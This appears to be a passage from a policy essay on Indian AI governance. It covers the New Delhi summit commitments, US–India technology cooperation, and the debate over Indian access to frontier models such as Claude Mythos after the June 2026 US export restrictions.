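- **The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments**, which thirteen companies signed, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI. They promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in neglected languages and cultures.
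- **The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI**, a voluntary framework on access to computing, data and other basic resources, with 25 countries and organisations behind it.
- **The Global AI Impact Commons**, a platform for sharing projects that worked in one country so that others can copy them.

Companies also announced more than $200 billion of AI investment, and India set a target of 100,000 graphics processors by the end of 2026. This was a success for India as a host and a market. The gains for poorer countries are less certain, because the charter does not require anyone to provide computing power, and even the Carnegie India collection raises the question of whether the Commons will become another underused international platform.

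### Whether the summits abandoned safety

Governments used the term "AI safety" 15 times in the Bletchley declaration, 14 times in Seoul and six times in Paris, by Singh and colleagues' count. In New Delhi, at an event Brookings calls "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", they did not use the word "safety" at all. Word counts are a crude measure, and the New Delhi signatories did call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of public trust. But companies' commitments changed too. In Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it, while nothing they signed in New Delhi addresses whether a model is too dangerous to release.

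Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later called the summit "extremely disorganised", which caused a row between India's two main parties. Outlook India's *Can India Win the AI Race?* (2026) quotes him explaining a group photograph for which the organisers had told everyone to hold hands, so the remark has no bearing on safety.

Deshmukh and colleagues, writing a month before the summit, accept that safety has faded from the series, but they also criticise the earlier safety summits. In their view, voluntary promises create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before, and the early meetings neglected workers, competition and children. They expected New Delhi to rely on voluntary promises again. Indian start-ups would build applications on foreign models, foreign companies would keep control, and the government would leave regulation to software and goodwill.

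Chaudhuri's side can reasonably reply that a binding text would have lost the United States, which has the leading AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Britain and the United States had refused to sign the Paris statement, but both signed in New Delhi. One of the summit's working groups also proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of testing resources for developing countries. The promises made in Seoul were voluntary too, so New Delhi did not give up any enforceable rule.

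Britain and the United States have dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, but Singh and colleagues write that the renamed bodies test models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Both countries have thus kept the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk, which are missing from Chaudhuri's hub and from the first projects of India's institute. Supporters can also cite the name changes, but these help their case less than they seem to.

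### Indian arguments for going further

Some pressure for stronger rules comes from inside India. Policy Circle complains that the country tends to impose sudden bans because it lacks consistent oversight. In September 2026, *The door is open* in the Hindustan Times argued that Indian legislation could immediately help set the direction of AI safety.

The most ambitious proposal is in Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit*, written before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. It proposes that India rally developing countries behind a limit of 10²⁸ computing operations for training any model. India's own models then used about 10²³, or 100,000 times less, so the limit would not prevent anything India was close to doing. But it would bind only the countries and companies at the frontier, and they would have to accept both the limit and outside audits. Kratsios's speech suggests that Washington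 would not.

Dataquest's *India can export AI trust as a service* argues that India could become an independent tester of other people's AI systems, a step it could take alone, and that a large buyer can change a company's behaviour. A speaker from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, cited Italy, which blocked ChatGPT in 2023. He said OpenAI added new data controls within a week. It took closer to four weeks, but Italy did get results, and India is a far bigger market.

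This idea fits Chaudhuri's own argument better than he has acknowledged. He said in December 2026 that leading technology companies see India as one of their largest growth markets. If so, India could require companies to share test results, or to give its safety institute early access, before they sell to the government. That would slow adoption a little in the riskiest uses and need not affect a crop adviser.

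Models with strong hacking ability, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, make the question more urgent. India's existing defences are mainly agencies that protect networks and respond to attacks, such as CERT-In, the national computer emergency team. They can warn a power company about a flaw, but measuring what a new model can do before criminals have something similar is a different job. The government's published policy allows for new laws later. The guidelines committee rejected a separate law only because of how it assessed the risks in 2025, and it put new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities" on its long-term list. The capability and partners Jaishankar wants would help India defend itself but would not require a developer to show that a model is safe.

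The safety institute could start without a new law, but it would need access to the models it tests. Open models are easy to download. For access to the strongest closed models, the institute depends on the companies and, increasingly, on the US government, so any deal on access for Indian users would be more useful if it also covered Indian testers.

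## US–India technology cooperation and access to frontier AI

Long before access to any AI model was restricted, Indian officials were used to asking the United States for technology it would not sell freely. Chaudhuri followed two official programmes meant to ease access to such technology, iCET under President Biden and TRUST under President Trump. His 2026 proposal for a Trusted AI Corridor draws on that history.

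### iCET

ORF America's *Why Technology Alliances Matter* describes AI, quantum computing, semiconductors and advanced communications as central to the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET). Officials also used it for defence, space and biotechnology. The two countries' national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, launched iCET in January 2023 and oversaw it themselves. Their seniority mattered because, in Chaudhuri's account, export waivers for India have always needed determined supporters inside the US government and, eventually, a push from the White House.

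Chaudhuri assesses iCET in *100 Days of TRUST and Trump* (Chaudhuri, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025), a collection by five Carnegie India scholars. He wrote the first chapter and co-wrote the second with Amlan Mohanty, while colleagues wrote those on medicines, space and semiconductors. He thinks iCET did better in semiconductors, defence and space, and in starting a formal dialogue on export controls, than in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. He thinks worry about China made officials "work overtime" to clear jet engines, chip plants and armed drones for India. His is an insider's assessment, based largely on conversations with officials and companies.

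The failure on AI was embarrassing. Just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put India in a second tier of countries and limited how much computing power they could import. Indians told Chaudhuri that iCET was supposed to be a business-class corridor and the new rule had put them at the back of coach. India's supporters in the White House had lost to officials focused on China. It seems two powerful advisers could push through an engine deal but had much less control over a global rule.

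### TRUST and the trade dispute

TRUST, short for "Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology", dates from February 2025. Its "central pillar" was a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India. Chaudhuri found it more businesslike than iCET, with officials under pressure to deliver within the year, but short on strategy. American officials avoided mentioning China, and he could not tell what place India had in the White House's thinking. He objected to talk of handing TRUST to the deputy national security advisers, because he doubted that divided bureaucracies would move without a signal from the top.

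He also reported that the technology plans depended on a trade agreement, which proved a good warning. In August 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Indian goods to 50 percent, half of that as a penalty for buying Russian oil. The two governments did not reach an interim trade deal until February 2026. Technology cooperation survived the dispute better than he might have feared, as its main recommendations show.

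Chaudhuri and Mohanty drew these recommendations in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (2025) from a closed meeting of officials, companies, lawyers and civil society at the April 2025 summit, so some are the participants' ideas as much as the authors'.

They accepted that Washington had to stop chips from being smuggled to its adversaries, but wanted looser limits for India. The diffusion rule capped India at 50,000 graphics processors, or roughly 17,000 of the newest kind, and stopped American cloud companies from placing more than 7 percent of their capacity in any one country under such a cap. They asked for caps that reflected a country's population, use of AI and friendliness to the United States. The Trump administration went further and rescinded the rule.

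The interim trade deal then promised more trade in graphics processors. An analyst quoted by Business Today called the promise a signal of stable policy, "not a legally binding commitment". India could already buy advanced chips freely, so the deal mostly reduced the fear of losing access. That fear was reasonable. An Indian data-centre executive estimated imports at 20,000 to 25,000 high-end processors a year, enough to reach the old cap in about two years.

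In November 2026 the US Commerce Department required new licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil. India is not one of them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also restricts chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, which limits the customers an Indian data centre can serve.

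For data centres, Chaudhuri and Mohanty wanted dedicated power zones, American gas, more transformers, a single office for approvals and help with finance. They thought small nuclear reactors would take too long, at six to seven years. Private money arrived anyway. Jaishankar and Bean, in *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*, list $15 billion from Google, $17.5 billion from Microsoft and $35 billion from Amazon, and India has given data centres a 21-year tax holiday. (Dhruva Jaishankar, who runs ORF America, is the foreign minister's son.)

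Approvals have improved less. In February 2026, SCSP's *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact*, written with ORF America, still recommended creating a single approvals office. In June, Jaishankar and Bean wrote that import authorisations could take four or five months, and that those for undersea cables could take eight.

Computing power may not have been India's main constraint. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* (October 2026) found that India's domestic computing capacity was "severely underutilized" even at subsidised prices.

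Participants at the April 2025 meeting also wanted a joint statement backing American open models and a promise to keep export controls off them. They feared that Indian developers would otherwise build on Chinese models. Washington has still not solved this problem. Thakker writes in *Distillation Under TRUST* (2026) that Chinese open models are "winning the Global South".

In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains, and signed an AI Opportunity Partnership with Washington. In November it joined a further declaration on semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). These supply-chain agreements cover the inputs to AI, so a country with a secure supply of chips can still suddenly lose access to a model.

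### The case for a Trusted AI Corridor

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company said had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Because attackers could also use the model to find flaws to exploit, Anthropic gave it to only a few dozen American enterprises, so that they could fix their software first. The White House reportedly blocked wider access. In *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, published that May, Chaudhuri (2026) asked how India could get access.

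Chaudhuri expected American companies and the US government to decide together who would get access to frontier AI next, and he expected export controls eventually. Their main worry would be distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. He thought allies such as Japan, South Korea, Germany and Australia would be among the first to get access, because many already have procedures for proving who uses controlled American technology. Britain's AI Security Institute was already testing Mythos.

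India has no such template. It is not a treaty ally of the United States and has had to negotiate hard for each exception, from the nuclear agreement of 2005–2008 to jet engines and drones. In *Forged in Crisis*, Chaudhuri treats staying outside an alliance as compatible with American help. India and Britain have had a Technology Security Initiative since July 2024, covering AI, semiconductors and other fields. But Britain cannot pass on a model that an American company controls, so the initiative cannot replace a deal with Washington.

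Chaudhuri then considers alternatives to American models. He estimates that comparable Chinese models are seven to eighteen months behind. Even when they arrive, he thinks it would be "bordering on reckless" to use a closed Chinese model to look for weaknesses in Indian systems, given the two countries' militarised border. Chinese open models are more promising. Some engineers think they can make them safe, strategists dislike the idea of using them, and Indian developers mostly ignore the politics. India's own models are improving but cannot yet replace the others. Chaudhuri concludes that India has to rely for now on American models running on American companies' servers, and that it should have the best ones.

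Chaudhuri therefore proposes a corridor, a set of protocols agreed by the two governments and the companies, under which Indian users, businesses and officials could legally use the top models. He argues that the United States would benefit too, because people who build on American technology are less likely to turn to China's. He writes that access is something "any party can grant — or withhold", and warns that if American companies invest in India but cannot share their best models there, New Delhi will probably make market access harder and look elsewhere.

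The essay leaves out most of what the protocols would contain. Chaudhuri says governments and companies must define the assurances, but he doesn't say who would qualify, who would check on them or how much notice Washington would give before cutting anyone off. Disagreement over these details could easily prevent a deal. For example, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days on Fable 5, a later model, to help it catch misuse. If the same rule applied to India's cyber defenders, a foreign company would hold a month's record of the weak points they had been examining. India would want an exemption, but Washington might see that record as its best protection against misuse.

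### What happened to Indian access

*Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, in the Free Press Journal, reports that a few unnamed Indian organisations received Mythos Preview in early June 2026 through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws. Jaishankar and Bean count India among the first countries to benefit when Anthropic widened access. Chaudhuri had expected India to come later in the order.

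On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Because Anthropic could not enforce the ban selectively, it switched off both models for everyone.

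This was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Chaudhuri had foreseen such controls less than a month earlier, but he had not foreseen that users in allied countries such as Britain and Japan would lose access along with Indians. A corridor that only gave India the same status as those allies would therefore not have protected its access that day.

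India's top IT official, S. Krishnan, raised the matter in Washington later that month. Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI* quotes him as saying, "We can't have abrupt cutoffs." He said the Americans had indicated to India that access would not be an issue "for trusted partners". His US counterpart in the talks, Jacob Helberg, spoke more cautiously of a "gradual, measured approach". On June 30 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

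In mid-July the Indian government was still waiting for access to Mythos. Its cyber agency, CERT-In, was testing software with substitutes that offered about 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's capabilities, according to the IANS story *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). CERT-In had gained access by early November. In Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, IT ministry sources promised to go slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

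CERT-In got the model almost seven months after Anthropic announced it. By Chaudhuri's lower estimate, a Chinese company could have caught up in that time. India got access without a published corridor, but the delay was serious because the model's value lies in finding flaws before attackers do.

American rules are still hard to plan around. A June 2 executive order set up a voluntary system in which the government can examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with trusted partners, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The Center for American Progress writes that the administration reportedly finished the details of the voluntary system in August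 but did not publish them. Indian negotiators may therefore be unable to read the rules of the system they would be seeking to join.

Chaudhuri's threat about market access now looks weaker than his commercial argument. India had a strong reason to retaliate in June but does not seem to have done so. It kept courting data-centre investors and signed another supply-chain declaration with Washington. India has some power over Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have committed tens of billions of dollars, but less over Anthropic, which had 5.8 percent of its customer base in India in 2025. The US government made the June decision, so punishing the companies would have been an indirect way to change it.

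Customers responded as Chaudhuri had predicted. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, reports that during the shutdown the AI start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to China's DeepSeek, and that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. This shift to Chinese models should worry Washington more than a hint about Indian regulation. According to the same article, Mohanty, Chaudhuri's co-author on the 2025 recommendations, became Anthropic's head of policy in India in April 2026, so he now works for one of the companies that would have to agree to a corridor.

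### Should India build its own?

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian model developer Sarvam AI, concluded from the events of June that India should stop asking for access to frontier AI. He had already warned of "technological colonisation", and Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) contrasts his view with that of Nandan Nilekani, who wants India to be the world's capital of AI uses. In October, Raghavan was still urging India to build its own AI to avoid becoming a "digital colony", according to Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026).

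Raghavan sells Indian models and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but no protocol can fully remove the risk he describes, because a future US government can break or reinterpret it. A model running on Indian computers under Indian control would keep working if that happened. The Indian government has drawn a similar conclusion. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that it began planning domestically controlled AI infrastructure after the June order.

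Chaudhuri welcomes Indian models, though he sees "little choice" but to use American ones until India's are real alternatives. Market data support this view. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) reports that India had built two of the 257 models on sale in August 2026 and used American and Chinese models for almost all of its AI work. The headline adds that the Indian model is also the weakest.

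But he does not explain how the waiting would end. If American models are always better and easy to get, Indian companies have less reason to pay for Indian ones, and the wait could be long. Joshi (2026) argues in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

Thakker proposes a US–India corridor for distillation under TRUST, which would give Indian developers permission to use American models to train their own. This might solve the problem, because if India kept the resulting models, nobody could switch them off from abroad. But Washington would have to license the technique it most fears in Chinese hands and trust India to stop these models from leaking.

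### Second-best options and cheap engines

In May 2026 Chaudhuri wrote that without a corridor India would be "perennially reliant on second-best options". In December he told a reporter, in remarks published by webindia123, that "at some level, models will be commoditised". If models become interchangeable, second-best options will be good enough and the corridor will hardly be worth the diplomatic effort.

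He could partly answer this by saying that in May he was writing about the present and in December about the future. What a leading model can do today will probably be cheap in a year or two, as Chinese and open-model developers catch up. But by then the leading companies will have something better, so the newest model may always be scarce, even as older ones get cheaper.

How much losing access to a frontier model matters depends on the work. When Claude's strongest models became unavailable in June, Lindy found a replacement for its whole business. CERT-In's substitutes, reportedly at 60 to 70 percent of Mythos, were less satisfactory, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender's model missed. The IANS story does not explain how anyone measured that percentage.

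Even if AI models became commodities, India would still depend on foreign developers, because the best open models are Chinese. India could keep using any model it had already downloaded, whatever Beijing decided, but Chinese companies could stop publishing new ones.

All this suggests a narrower corridor than the one Chaudhuri proposed, which would give access to Indian users, enterprises and officials. The case is strongest for CERT-In, the operators of banks and power grids, and the safety institute, because they need a new model before attackers have one as capable. Most start-ups can wait. A short list would also be easier for US officials to accept, since they see every additional user as another chance for someone to copy the model.
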